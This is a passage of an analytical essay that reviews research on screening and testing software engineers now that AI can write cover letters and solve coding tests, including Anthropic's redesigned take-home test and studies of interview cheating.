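In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much missing tasks and developers affected the result. The speed-up was 6% over the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. The developer who gained most was about 25% faster. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the estimate to 20%. This is a rough guess, but it shows how much the result depends on work that nobody submitted.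 METR thought developers in early 2026 were probably gaining more from AI than they had a year earlier.

Other researchers have had the same problem. Microsoft ended its Copilot trial early because developers in the comparison group wanted the tool. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin could trust the comparison only after they moved to a platform that let them record screens.

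An employer who asks candidates to work without AI can expect similar problems. Some candidates will decline, and some will use AI anyway. Those who comply may be out of practice. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If such a candidate works slowly, the employer cannot easily tell how much is due to lack of practice and how much to ability.

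### The speed people feel

Researchers can still ask people how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (METR, May 2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how AI changed the value of their work, and the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

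Speed can rise more than value because people start doing tasks that are only worth doing when they are quick. If the mid-level engineer has an agent build a chart of refunds in an hour that would have taken him a week by hand, he has worked about forty times as fast. But if nobody needed the chart, the company has gained very little. METR therefore distinguishes between the gain on tasks people would have done anyway, the gain on new tasks, and the gain in value in another note from May 2026, *Task Substitution and Uplift*. For the billing company, only the gain in value bears on whether he can do her job.

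METR suspects that even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two of the questions. It could examine the finished work of only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. People who used AI more also reported larger gains. That fits the argument that AI widens gaps, but it could also be because people who believe in AI use it more.

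*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of studies of coding assistants, found that effects were more often positive when researchers asked for people's impressions than when they measured results. An engineer who says that AI makes her three times as fast may be right, but an employer should not use that claim to rank her above a colleague who claims to be twice as fast with it.

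### Giving everyone the same AI

METR's newest experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), has no condition without AI. In this pilot from November, METR again randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for training AI models run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

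An employer could reverse this design and compare the people by giving both engineers the same tasks, model, time and spending limit. If each candidate used a different tool, the employer could easily mistake a difference between the tools for a difference between the engineers. The 1.8 figure comes from a single AI research task, but it is close to the twofold difference that Prechelt found between typical programmers in the slower and faster halves of a group.

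The tasks should include some that the agent gets wrong. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed data on 1,621 people, some of whom received advice from an AI that they could not question. Those who received advice gained almost entirely by accepting it when it was correct, and they did worse than people working alone on every question that the AI got wrong. They also differed in how readily they accepted advice, and in some tasks this varied nearly as much as their own judgement did. An engineer who merges whatever the agent returns will look excellent on tasks that the agent does well, so the employer will only discover the habit on tasks that the agent gets wrong.

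The company would also have to repeat the comparison when its tools change, because the engineer who does better with this year's agent may not do better with next year's. Riedl and Weidmann could not test whether people who work well with one model also work well with another, because each person in their main data used only one.

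## Screening applications written with AI

Giving applicants the same tasks and the same agent takes days, so an employer can do this only with a few finalists. Suppose the billing company received 300 applications for its opening and chose its two candidates by reading résumés and cover letters. People who screened engineers this way made many mistakes even before applicants had AI. Applicants can now produce a detailed letter in seconds, which has made letters less useful to employers. It is less clear how much this has worsened hiring.

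### How well people judge engineers' résumés

Recruiters usually make the first cut, and many of them cannot read code. In *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, Lerner and Bergman asked 76 technical recruiters to judge about 30 engineers' résumés each, collecting nearly 2,200 judgments of over 1,000 résumés. The recruiters said whether they would interview each engineer and how likely the engineer was to pass a technical interview. All the engineers had taken mock interviews with interviewing.io, which sells interview practice. A recruiter's decision counted as correct if they chose to interview an engineer who had passed the first mock interview, or chose not to interview one who had failed it.

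The recruiters were right 55% of the time, and they were far too confident. Engineers passed 47% of the time when recruiters put their chance of passing at 5% or less, and 64% of the time when recruiters put it at 95% or more. Two recruiters who read the same résumé agreed on whether to interview the engineer 64% of the time, but they would have agreed 53% of the time by chance, because recruiters said yes to 62% of résumés.

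Recruiters most often explained a rejection by citing a missing skill, but the best predictor of rejection was never having worked for a well-known technology company. Recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. They were more accurate when they spent more than 45 seconds, but the extra time may not be the cause, because they chose how long to spend.

Lerner runs interviewing.io, which benefits if employers trust résumés less and its interviews more. The company's own interviews also determined who counted as a good engineer, and a single interview is a noisy measure of ability. Suppose it is as reliable as one of the programming exercises that Nichols analysed, with an *r* of 0.5, and half the engineers pass. Even someone who knew every engineer's true ability would then predict the result correctly only 75% of the time. The recruiters' 55% is therefore a little better than it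 looks, but it is still only a fifth of the way from the 50% expected from guessing to that 75%.

Being able to read code may not help much. About ten years earlier, for *Resumes suck. Here's the data*, Lerner showed 51 résumés to 152 people, including engineers and hiring managers. They were right 53% of the time. Engineers scored 54%, hiring managers 48%, and recruiters 52% or 56% depending on whether they worked for one employer or for an agency, but all these differences could be due to chance. Since 64% of the résumés came from strong engineers, anyone who said yes to all of them would have beaten every group. Lerner decided which engineers were strong, mostly from her experience of placing them in jobs, so this is weaker evidence than the later study. Both results suggest that a résumé contains little of what an employer needs to know, whoever reads it.

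### Why a letter can be informative

A cover letter can help an employer even if it contains no useful information, because writing it can reveal the applicant's ability. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, used education as his main example to explain how an action can do this. The action must be easier for able people than for others, and the reward must make it worthwhile for them but not for others.

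Suppose half of the billing company's 300 applicants would be good at the job. A letter that discusses how refunds should work in a billing system improves an applicant's chances by enough to be worth $120. A strong engineer can write one in an hour. A weaker engineer needs five hours, because he first has to learn how such systems work. If an hour of their time is worth $40, the letter costs her $40 and him $200. She gains $80 by writing it, while he would lose $80 and sends a generic letter instead. The company can therefore pick out the strong applicants by seeing who wrote about refunds, because

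cost to a strong applicant < reward < cost to a weaker applicant

or, here, $40 < $120 < $200.

Now suppose that AI can write the letter for either of them in three minutes, at a cost of $2. Both gain $118 by sending one, so both do. Strong engineers now send half of the detailed letters and make up half of all applicants, so the company learns nothing from reading the letters. Once the company ignores them, the reward for sending one disappears. The strong engineer has no reason to spend an hour writing her own letter if the company cannot tell it from his.

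The letter was informative because it cost the weaker engineer more than it was worth to him. Even an expensive AI tool could change that. If the tool produced a letter for $100, the weaker engineer would buy one, because the reward is $120, while the stronger engineer would write her own for $40. The company would get a detailed letter from each and couldn't tell from the letters who was the stronger engineer.

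Real letters never separated people this neatly, since some strong engineers write badly and some weak ones write well. To measure how much information employers have lost, researchers need to know how much employers could learn from letters before applicants used AI.

### Letters on a freelance market

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short proposal. They studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18 on how closely they responded to the particular job. The website also recorded how long most freelancers took between opening a job post and applying.

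Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26. The average freelancer spent only a minute and a half on an application. Those who spent longer sent better-tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star review. A well-tailored proposal was therefore a sign of the effort that predicted good work.

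By 2024, the same improvement in tailoring was worth only $15, and tailoring no longer predicted a five-star finish. Proposals written with the website's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among AI-written proposals, the ones that took longer scored lower. The time a freelancer spent still predicted good work, but employers could not see that time and could no longer infer it from the proposal.

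Galdin and Silbert estimated how this affects who gets hired by modeling the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removing all the information that proposals had carried. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The other things employers could see, such as reputation and country, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Able freelancers also tended to charge more, which hurt them once employers had little besides price to judge them by. Freelancers who were among both the most able and the most expensive lost the most, with 24% fewer hires.

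These changes in hiring come from a simulation that estimates freelancers' ability from their prices and the effort they put into proposals, without testing their code. It also assumes that proposals became worthless, although employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. The simulated employers lost almost nothing overall, because the weaker freelancers they hired were cheaper and average pay fell by 5%. If the billing company offered a fixed salary and hired a weaker engineer by mistake, it would still pay the full salary.

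*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) examines the same website's launch of its AI tool in April 2023. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers could not see who had used it. The study compared freelancers with and without access, before and after the launch, using 5.8 million applications for jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a language for building websites. Using the tool made a proposal about 1.3 standard deviations better tailored. Freelancers whose earlier proposals were the least tailored gained the most, as one would expect if AI makes weaker applicants' letters more like those of stronger ones.

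After the launch, the link between a well-tailored proposal and a private message from the employer, usually the first step towards being hired, weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the others. Some of the others may have been written with ChatGPT, but freelancers who wrote their own proposals probably also lost some of the benefit of tailoring them. Employers who had hired on the website before reacted more strongly than those who had not.

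Employers also gave 22% more weight to a freelancer's reputation score when deciding whom to contact, though not when deciding whom to hire. The share of jobs filled, the share completed and the prices paid did not change detectably. This does not fit easily with the simulation, in which pay fell. The results may differ because employers could still rely on reviews and private conversations, or because the study covered only five months after the launch. Who got the jobs could also have changed without affecting these overall figures. Both studies used data from the same website, so their agreement that proposals lost value is weaker evidence than the same finding from two separate markets would be.

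### Telling experts from non-experts

Neither study could compare employers' judgments with an independent measure of ability. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) made that comparison in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, using an experiment they ran in 2023. They recruited 343 people to write pitches and 801 to judge them. About half of each group dealt with job applications and the rest with business ideas for investors. Every job applicant had worked in either data science or management consulting but wrote a letter for each field, as an expert in one and a pretender in the other. Applicants first wrote each letter without ChatGPT and could then use it to rewrite the letter.

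The judges had hiring experience in the relevant field. Each read eight letters, knowing which involved ChatGPT, and estimated the probability that the writer had worked in the field. Across the hiring and investment halves of the experiment, ChatGPT increased the judges' errors by 4% to 9%.

That range comes from measures on a logarithmic scale. The squared error, the square of the gap between the judge's probability and the truth (1 for an expert and 0 for a non-expert), rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance. Since half of the writers were experts, a judge who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Even without ChatGPT, the judges did worse than that because they were too confident, so they had little accuracy to lose. Overall, they put the chance that the writer was an expert above 60% for 36% of the experts' pitches and 32% of the non-experts' pitches.

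The judges' average estimate of the chance that a writer was an expert was 45% with or without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT made the pitches more alike in quality, which left the judges less certain about who was an expert. They were willing to pay about $2 more per pitch for a costlier check, such as a background investigation of a job applicant.

### When AI makes screening better

ChatGPT did not reduce accuracy for every group of writers. Cowgill and colleagues explain why with a model in which the quality of a letter is

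*s* = *a* + *e* + *g* + *ε*

Here *a* is the effort the applicant puts in, *e* is expertise, *g* is how much AI improves this applicant's letter, and *ε* is luck. The employer sees only *s* and wants to know *e*.

Suppose an expert's letter would score 6 without AI and a non-expert's would score 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's letter and 3 to the non-expert's, both score 7 and the employer cannot tell the applicants apart. If AI instead adds 4 points to the expert's letter and 1 to the non-expert's, they score 10 and 5, and the difference is easier to see than it was without AI.

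AI improves screening only if the extra help it gives experts outweighs the noise it adds. That noise arises because people also differ in how well they use AI for reasons unrelated to expertise, which makes letters harder to interpret. In one of the paper's illustrations, expertise and luck have equal variance and the benefit from AI has twice the variance of either. The correlation between expertise and the benefit from AI then has to exceed about 0.44 before AI makes the employer more accurate. In principle, screening could also improve if AI helped non-experts so much more that the worst letters came from experts, but Cowgill and colleagues think this unlikely.

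In the experiment, AI helped non-experts slightly more on average. But among writers from countries where English is not a main language, it helped experts more, perhaps because they knew the English terms of their field and could guide ChatGPT better. ChatGPT made judges' errors about 16% smaller for these writers and about 19% larger for writers from English-speaking countries, on the logarithmic measure of squared error. The groups did not differ significantly on a second measure, the judges' uncertainty, so the result needs repeating.

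Simpler writing tools may also help employers. Cui, Dias and Ye cite work by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, who found that a tool mainly for correcting spelling and grammar helped applicants get hired without making employers less satisfied. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) attributes the extra hiring to clearer résumés. Such a tool can remove mistakes that hide what an engineer has done, but one that writes the whole letter can also supply knowledge the engineer lacks.

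*Screening AI-equipped applicants* proves that as applicants differ more and more in an unproductive skill at improving their applications, the benefit of reading those applications shrinks towards zero under any scoring rule. Skill with AI is at least partly productive for the billing company, which wants engineers who use AI well. But getting a chatbot to write a good letter is very different from noticing that an agent has copied a tax calculation, so a letter is weak evidence of the skill the company needs.

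Trying to detect AI-written letters is not promising either. Cui, Dias and Ye describe detection tools as unreliable, and most applicants who use AI to write a letter are doing something the job would allow.

### What employers can use instead

An employer could have software read the applications. Lerner and Bergman trained two simple models on the interview results of other engineers, along with their years of experience, whether they had attended a top school or worked for a top company, and their race and gender. The better model predicted results more accurately than the recruiters did. Using race or gender this way would be illegal in many countries, and few employers have thousands of interview results to train a model on. An employer could instead ask a general chatbot to rank the letters. But *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that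 AI evaluators preferred letters from particular models regardless of how good the candidate was, so an applicant could do better by switching chatbots.

Work history is harder to fake. AI can make a routine job sound impressive, but it cannot change who employed an engineer or for how long, and the billing company can check both. Lerner and Bergman found that recruiters overestimated the chances of engineers from top companies by only 4 percentage points on average. However, a recent job may show little about how well an engineer works without AI, because the engineer may have used an AI agent throughout.

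None of these studies tested references. AI can write a reference letter as easily as a cover letter, so a phone call is probably more useful. The company could ask a former manager to describe the last serious failure the engineer dealt with and say who found the cause. Applicants choose their own referees, so the answers will still be kinder than average, although some managers think less of people they know to be using AI.

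Freelancers also have public reviews. On Freelancer.com, a good reputation score predicted that a job would end in a five-star review, both before and after ChatGPT. But the score was a weak indicator of the ability that proposals used to reveal, and Cowgill and colleagues warn that public ratings tend to rise over time, particularly when both sides rate each other. If an agent did most of the work, a five-star review is reasonable evidence that the freelancer can deliver a similar job with a similar agent, but much weaker evidence that they could repair the work if the agent failed.

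Many engineers include a portfolio of programs they have written, which seems closer to the job than a letter. In Lerner's earlier experiment, engineers were slightly better at judging résumés that listed projects or clearly explained what the applicant had worked on, but that was long before AI could write a whole program. A small booking app might once have taken a strong engineer a weekend and a beginner three months, so finishing one was some evidence of skill. An agent can now build it for either of them in an afternoon, so the argument about letters applies to the app too.

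A program that strangers have used for several years is more informative, especially if there is a public record of the faults they reported and the engineer's responses. AI can help with each repair, but the engineer still had to keep the program working through years of changes. Few engineers have such a record, though, because most of their code belongs to their employers and is not public.

### Whom a retreat to credentials harms

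If cover letters and small projects lose their value, employers may rely more on degrees and past jobs at famous companies. A degree is still expensive to obtain, although AI may have made it easier to pass some courses without learning the material. Employers can learn something about applicants from these credentials, but the credentials can still be a poor way to choose between them.

Suppose 60 of the billing company's 300 applicants have worked for a famous technology company, and 60% of them would be good at the job. Half of the other 240 would also be good at it. If the billing company considers only the first group, 60% of its candidates are suitable, compared with 52% of all applicants. That improvement is small, and the billing company never looks at 120 of the 156 suitable engineers.

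Newcomers and people who entered the profession by an unusual route lose most from this. Lerner and Bergman describe an engineer who had studied chemical engineering, moved into software through security testing and a short training course, and reached a senior title within three years. Recruiters consistently rated his résumé poorly, but he was one of the best performers on interviewing.io. He is a single case, chosen by a company with an interest in making this point. A thoughtful letter may once have helped an applicant with a résumé like his, but AI has devalued the letter more than any other part of an application.

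Cui, Dias and Ye point out that their freelancers had visible reviews, which first-time job seekers mostly lack, so losing the letter as a signal could be worse in the ordinary job market. More newcomers may also be competing for attention. In Galdin and Silbert's data, freelancers who had not yet been hired on the website sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards.

Employers may also start to guess from demographic traits. Cowgill and colleagues mention that some employers in the United States relied more on race after "ban the box" laws stopped them from asking about criminal records on application forms. An employer who no longer trusts letters could similarly rely more on nationality or age, perhaps without noticing.

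Galdin and Silbert suggest hiring people for short periods and judging their work. This gives newcomers a chance to show what they can do, and the billing company's three-day exercise was a small version of it. But a trial of several weeks would exclude many good engineers who cannot leave their current jobs for an uncertain one. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, the judges who assessed job applicants were asked what they would rely on instead of letters. They most often chose interviews, which AI has also changed.

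Mistakes in the first cut are hard to see, whatever method an employer uses, because the employer never learns how good the rejected applicants were. The billing company could find out by interviewing a few randomly chosen rejected applicants alongside its preferred candidates, without telling the interviewers which are which. If both groups did equally well, the first cut would have been little better than choosing at random. The company would need to do this over several rounds of hiring, because with twenty people in each group, a difference of up to about 30 percentage points in the pass rate could be due to chance.

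## Testing and interviewing candidates when AI can pass the test

A test or an interview lets the employer watch some of what a letter only describes an engineer doing. But these methods predicted job performance less well than psychologists used to believe, even when candidates had to produce the answers themselves. If AI can produce the answers, a test can lose most of its value, depending on how good the AI is and how many people the employer wants to hire.

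### How well tests and interviews predict performance

Psychologists measure a hiring method's validity by correlating people's results on it with their performance at work, usually as rated by a supervisor. The best-known figures come from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the evidence and lowered most of those figures.

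| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance of picking the better of two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers against a standard they agreed on beforehand. A work sample is a task taken from the job, like the billing company's refund exercise. The last column applies the earlier formula to the 2022 figures, with the correlation in place of √*R*.

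The estimates fell mainly because earlier researchers had adjusted them upwards too far. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, its staff's scores vary less than its applicants' did, and the correlation between scores and job performance among staff understates how useful the test was. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. But *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that about 80% of the studies had tested people already in the job, whom employers had chosen on other grounds. Hiring had barely narrowed the range of those people's scores, so the usual adjustment was far too large. Some psychologists dispute the new figure for ability tests, although a later estimate is even lower, at 0.23.

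These figures are averages over many kinds of job, and the validity of structured interviews varies a lot. In about one setting in ten, it is probably below 0.18, which is no better than an ordinary chat. An employer can do better by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every combination of five common methods and got 0.47, compared with 0.51 using the older figures.

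### Interviews that reward rehearsal

In the usual coding interview, the candidate solves a small algorithm puzzle on a whiteboard or in a plain text editor, explaining each step while an interviewer watches. *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* (Brown and Vaishampayan, 2025) collects engineers' long-standing complaints that the puzzles seldom resemble the job, that an audience makes people perform worse, and that candidates with time to practise have an advantage. In a well-known example, Google turned down Max Howell after he failed to invert a binary tree on a whiteboard, even though most of its engineers used Homebrew, a tool he wrote.

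*How do Software Engineering Candidates Prepare for Technical Interviews?* (Bell, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 131 people who were preparing for such interviews, most of them reached through two practice websites. On average, they had worked in the industry for nine years and still spent about 6.5 hours a week preparing, though half spent four hours or less. An engineer with more time to prepare can therefore outscore an equally good one who is busy with small children.

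Romaniuk (2026) argues in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* that each interview question may be reasonable while the whole process covers far more than the job does. He rated 945 practice questions and judged that 80.5% tested knowledge that engineers use routinely or often. He also asked 911 engineers and managers to compare four periods since 2005, and they remembered interviews growing from about 1.3 hours over 2.5 rounds to 5.5 hours over 4.6 rounds. His respondents volunteered, and they rated periods in which they may never have interviewed, so these numbers reflect what people believe about the past. More rounds could at least make the result more reliable if each one tests something new.

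### How AI removes information from a test

Suppose ten candidates take an unsupervised coding test. Without AI they would score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Each can also give the test to an AI tool and submit its answer if that is better, so

submitted score = the higher of the candidate's own score and the tool's score

If the tool scores 60, the six candidates who would have scored 60 or less all submit 60, and the employer can tell only the top four apart. If the tool scores 90, nine candidates tie and the employer can identify only the best one.

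| Tool's score | Candidates tied | Pairs the employer can put in order, out of 45 | Average unaided score of the four people hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0 | 45 | 85 |
| 60 | 6 | 30 | 85 |
| 90 | 9 | 9 | 62.5 |

An employer hiring four people loses nothing when the tool scores 60, because the only candidates who tie are ones it would have rejected. When the tool scores 90, the employer can still identify the best candidate but has to pick the other three at random from the remaining nine, who are all tied. How well the test works depends on whether the tool can reach the employer's pass mark, so a single new model can make the test nearly useless.

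The example assumes that candidates add nothing to the tool's answer. If someone who would score 80 alone can improve the tool's 90 to 95, and a weaker candidate can't, their scores differ again. The scores then measure how well candidates work with AI, and the ranking may differ from the one they would get without it.

AI can also put a weaker candidate ahead of stronger ones, which is worse than a tie. Suppose the employer forbids AI and only the candidate who would have scored 20 uses it anyway. If the tool scores 90, that candidate ties with the second-best and finishes ahead of six more able candidates who followed the rules.

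### The Anthropic take-home test

Anthropic had this problem with its test for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on the specialised chips that AI models need. Tristan Hume, who designed the test, describes its history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. In late 2023 the company had more promising applicants than it could interview, so he spent two weeks designing a take-home task.

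Candidates received a simulated chip and a slow program for it, which searched through tree-shaped data one step at a time. They had four hours to find a bug in the program and then make it finish in as few clock cycles as possible. The chip could do many things at once, and candidates gained speed by finding ways to keep all of it busy. They worked on their own computers with nobody watching, and Anthropic allowed them to use AI, which it normally forbids in take-home tests.

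The test seemed to work well. One early candidate scored far above the rest, joined in February 2024 and soon found a way around a compiler fault that was holding up a launch. About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and Anthropic used it to hire most of its performance team. Several of the best hires came straight from university and had little on their résumés. This account comes from the test's designer, who gives no correlation between scores and later performance. Anthropic also never learned how well the people it rejected would have done.

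By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, like the lower six in the example when the tool scores 60. Hume then tried an early version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost everyone within the four hours.

Hume built a second version of the test that began where Opus 4 had started to struggle. According to documentation on Mintlify, the original program took 147,734 cycles and the new starting program took 18,532. He also gave the chip new features and cut the time limit to two hours, because candidates were taking weeks to find a free half-day.

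The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped where most people do, at what looked like a limit on how fast the chip could read its memory. When Hume told the model how few cycles were possible, it found a trick for getting past the limit. After two hours it had matched the best human result, which came from someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

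Some of Hume's colleagues wanted to ban AI. He expected a ban to be hard to enforce, and he thought that people who still mattered to the team's work should be able to stand out while using the tools they would have on the job. Others suggested passing only candidates who did much better than Claude did alone. Hume rejected this too, because people spent about half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. They would always be catching up with what Claude had already done, and their best strategy might be to watch it work.

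Hume next tried a harder problem based on some of his own work, and Opus 4.5 solved it when he gave it more time to think. Many engineers had struggled with similar problems, so the model had probably learned from their solutions. He then moved to puzzles inspired by a family of programming games. Candidates had to write very short programs using a tiny, awkward set of instructions. He supplied no debugging tools, so they also had to decide whether to build some. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle he tried it on. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues scored higher than any candidate.

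Hume regretted that the test no longer resembled the job, but wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". His team now mostly does difficult debugging, designs systems and works out how to check that they are correct, and he found these hard to test fairly in a few hours. Switching to puzzles may lose little predictive accuracy if they predict about as well as a general ability test, since the 2022 figures for ability tests and work samples are close. The loss would be larger if the later estimate of 0.23 for ability tests is right.

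Anthropic published the original test, and the investment firm Paradigm now hosts a public leaderboard for it. Hume and Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* report these results, where fewer cycles are better:

| Model | Time | Cycles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5, about equal to the best person in two hours | One casual session | 1,790 | Hume |
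| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | 1,579 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | 1,487 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved set-up | Many hours | 1,363 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 | Paradigm |
| GLM 5.2 | 48 hours | 1,404 | Paradigm |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 | Paradigm |

Paradigm's figures come from single runs that others may not be able to repeat. They also concern the test that Anthropic had already retired, so they are only indirect evidence about the puzzles. But Hume designed the puzzles to defeat Opus 4.5, and Fable 5 beat that model's best result on the old test by 27% in a few hours, so it would be risky to assume the puzzles still work.

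TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) reports that the engineering manager Felix Rieseberg stopped giving coding interviews in October 2026. The change applied to his own team, but Seldo's *A proposal* (2026) notes that people often misreport it as a company-wide policy.

### What an employer can do instead

| Option | What it measures | What it costs | What it misses |
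|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI and trust candidates | Ability without AI, among those who comply | Very little | Who complied |
| Ban AI and supervise | Ability without AI | Travel or monitoring, and staff time | How well candidates use AI |
| Allow AI, and score planning and checking | Ability with AI | Skilled interviewers and regular new tasks | What candidates can do when the AI fails |
| Set unfamiliar puzzles | Reasoning on problems that AI can't yet solve | Repeated redesign | Most of the ordinary job |
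| Ask candidates to explain and change their own work | Whether they understand the code | An engineer's time for every candidate | How they work over months |
| Pay for trial work | Work close to the real job | Wages and colleagues' time | Late faults, and people who cannot take the time off |

Brown and Vaishampayan found little research on how well alternatives to the usual coding interview work. Employers' reports of their current methods are therefore better evidence of which methods are practical than of which ones predict job performance.

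### Banning AI and catching people who use it

Employers disagree about whether to let candidates use AI. *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration* (Demir, 2026) cites a survey by the testing company CoderPad in which 34% of hiring leaders did not allow it. In *Four Years of GenAI* (Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), half of 24 hiring professionals allowed it in technical interviews. The others mostly wanted to see candidates' basic skills without help. Only 27% of the respondents were very confident that they could tell genuine skill from AI-assisted work.

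That lack of confidence seems justified. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How GenAI is reshaping tech hiring* describes an interviewing.io experiment in which candidates secretly used ChatGPT in 32 audio-only interviews. No interviewer reported noticing anything, and 81% of the candidates had not worried about being caught. Video makes cheating harder to hide, but interviewers may suspect anyone who pauses to think or looks away from the screen.

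Most figures on how many candidates cheat come from companies that sell tests or monitoring. Woven, which runs technical assessments, told The Pragmatic Engineer that it caught between 7% and 25% of candidates using AI where the employer had banned it. CodeSignal (2026) reported that the rate of attempted cheating and fraud in its supervised tests rose from 16% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and from 15% to 40% for entry-level jobs. CodeSignal benefits if employers worry about cheating, and its figures count flagged cases, not proven ones. They include copied answers and people who sat the test for someone else, and they can also rise because the company checks more closely. Among the flagged tests, 35% involved frequent glances off-screen and 23% involved unusually smooth typing, both of which honest people sometimes do.

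A system for detecting cheating can get the overall cheating rate about right and still flag many honest candidates. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates cheat, and the system flags 80% of them and 10% of the honest ones. It flags 160 cheaters and 80 honest candidates. That is 24% of all candidates, close to the true cheating rate of 20%, but a third of those flagged did not cheat.

Other evidence still suggests that cheating is common. HCAMag's *Google opts for in-person interviews amid surge in AI-aided candidates* reports that 20% of respondents to a poll on the anonymous app Blind said they used AI during job interviews. Many people in pilots run by Shen and Tamkin, who were not selling monitoring, also used AI against the rules. CodeSignal found that scores rose more than four times as much in unsupervised tests as in supervised ones, as one would expect if many unsupervised candidates had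 help.

Testing people in person is the most reliable way to enforce a ban on AI. *Major Companies Including Google and McKinsey Are Bringing Back In-Person Job Interviews* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Google requires at least one round in person and that McKinsey asks its hiring managers to arrange one. In-person rounds require travel and time, and some good engineers perform badly when watched. A short test without AI can also underrate engineers who are out of practice.

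Employers find out fairly soon when they have hired someone who interviews better than they work. One respondent told Mahmoud and colleagues about candidates who used AI to prepare very well for the interview but, once hired, worked below the expected level. Employers usually don't find out when they have rejected a good engineer because the candidate was wrongly flagged or was nervous at a whiteboard.

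### Letting candidates use AI

Some large employers now allow AI in part of the hiring process. Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* describes a pilot that Google planned for the second half of 2026, covering some junior and mid-level jobs in the United States. Candidates use an AI assistant to find faults in existing code and improve it, and interviewers also score how well they use the assistant. Northeastern University's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026), a guide from an interview-preparation company, describes an earlier version without AI, in which one candidate had 45 minutes to read unfamiliar code, write review comments and repair it by hand. Seldo reports that Meta has replaced one of its two onsite coding rounds, and according to the guide, the new round allows AI. In 2025, the design company Canva replaced its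 interview on computer science fundamentals with one in which candidates must use AI.

Elicit, which makes AI research software, describes its interviews in *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*. It sets more work than candidates can finish and watches what they do first, what they stop to check and whether they can defend their decisions. One strong candidate spent ten minutes reading the specification and planning, then noticed a gap that most others had missed and wrote down an assumption to fill it before letting an agent write any code. This candidate didn't finish everything but could explain every choice. Weaker candidates let the agent start at once and accepted large changes after a quick glance, which Elicit found more common than it had expected.

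The billing company could give both finalists the agent's refund code, with the copied tax calculation still in it, and ask them to get it ready for customers. The code passes its tests, so a candidate who relies on them will approve it, while one who asks where the tax rate comes from will probably find the copy. The company would need to include several such faults, because anyone can miss one.

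Scoring planning and judgement gives interviewers more room for bias than counting passed tests does. The company can limit this with a structured interview that uses the same task for everyone and a written description of good and poor answers. Two interviewers can score each candidate separately before discussing them. Romaniuk adds that a scorecard alone does not teach engineers how to interview, so they also need training.

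Tests can go out of date even when candidates are allowed to use AI. Elicit also wrote a take-home test that Opus 4.5 solved almost at the first attempt. Elicit now prefers tasks that depend on priorities and communication, which it expects to last longer than tasks that are simply hard.

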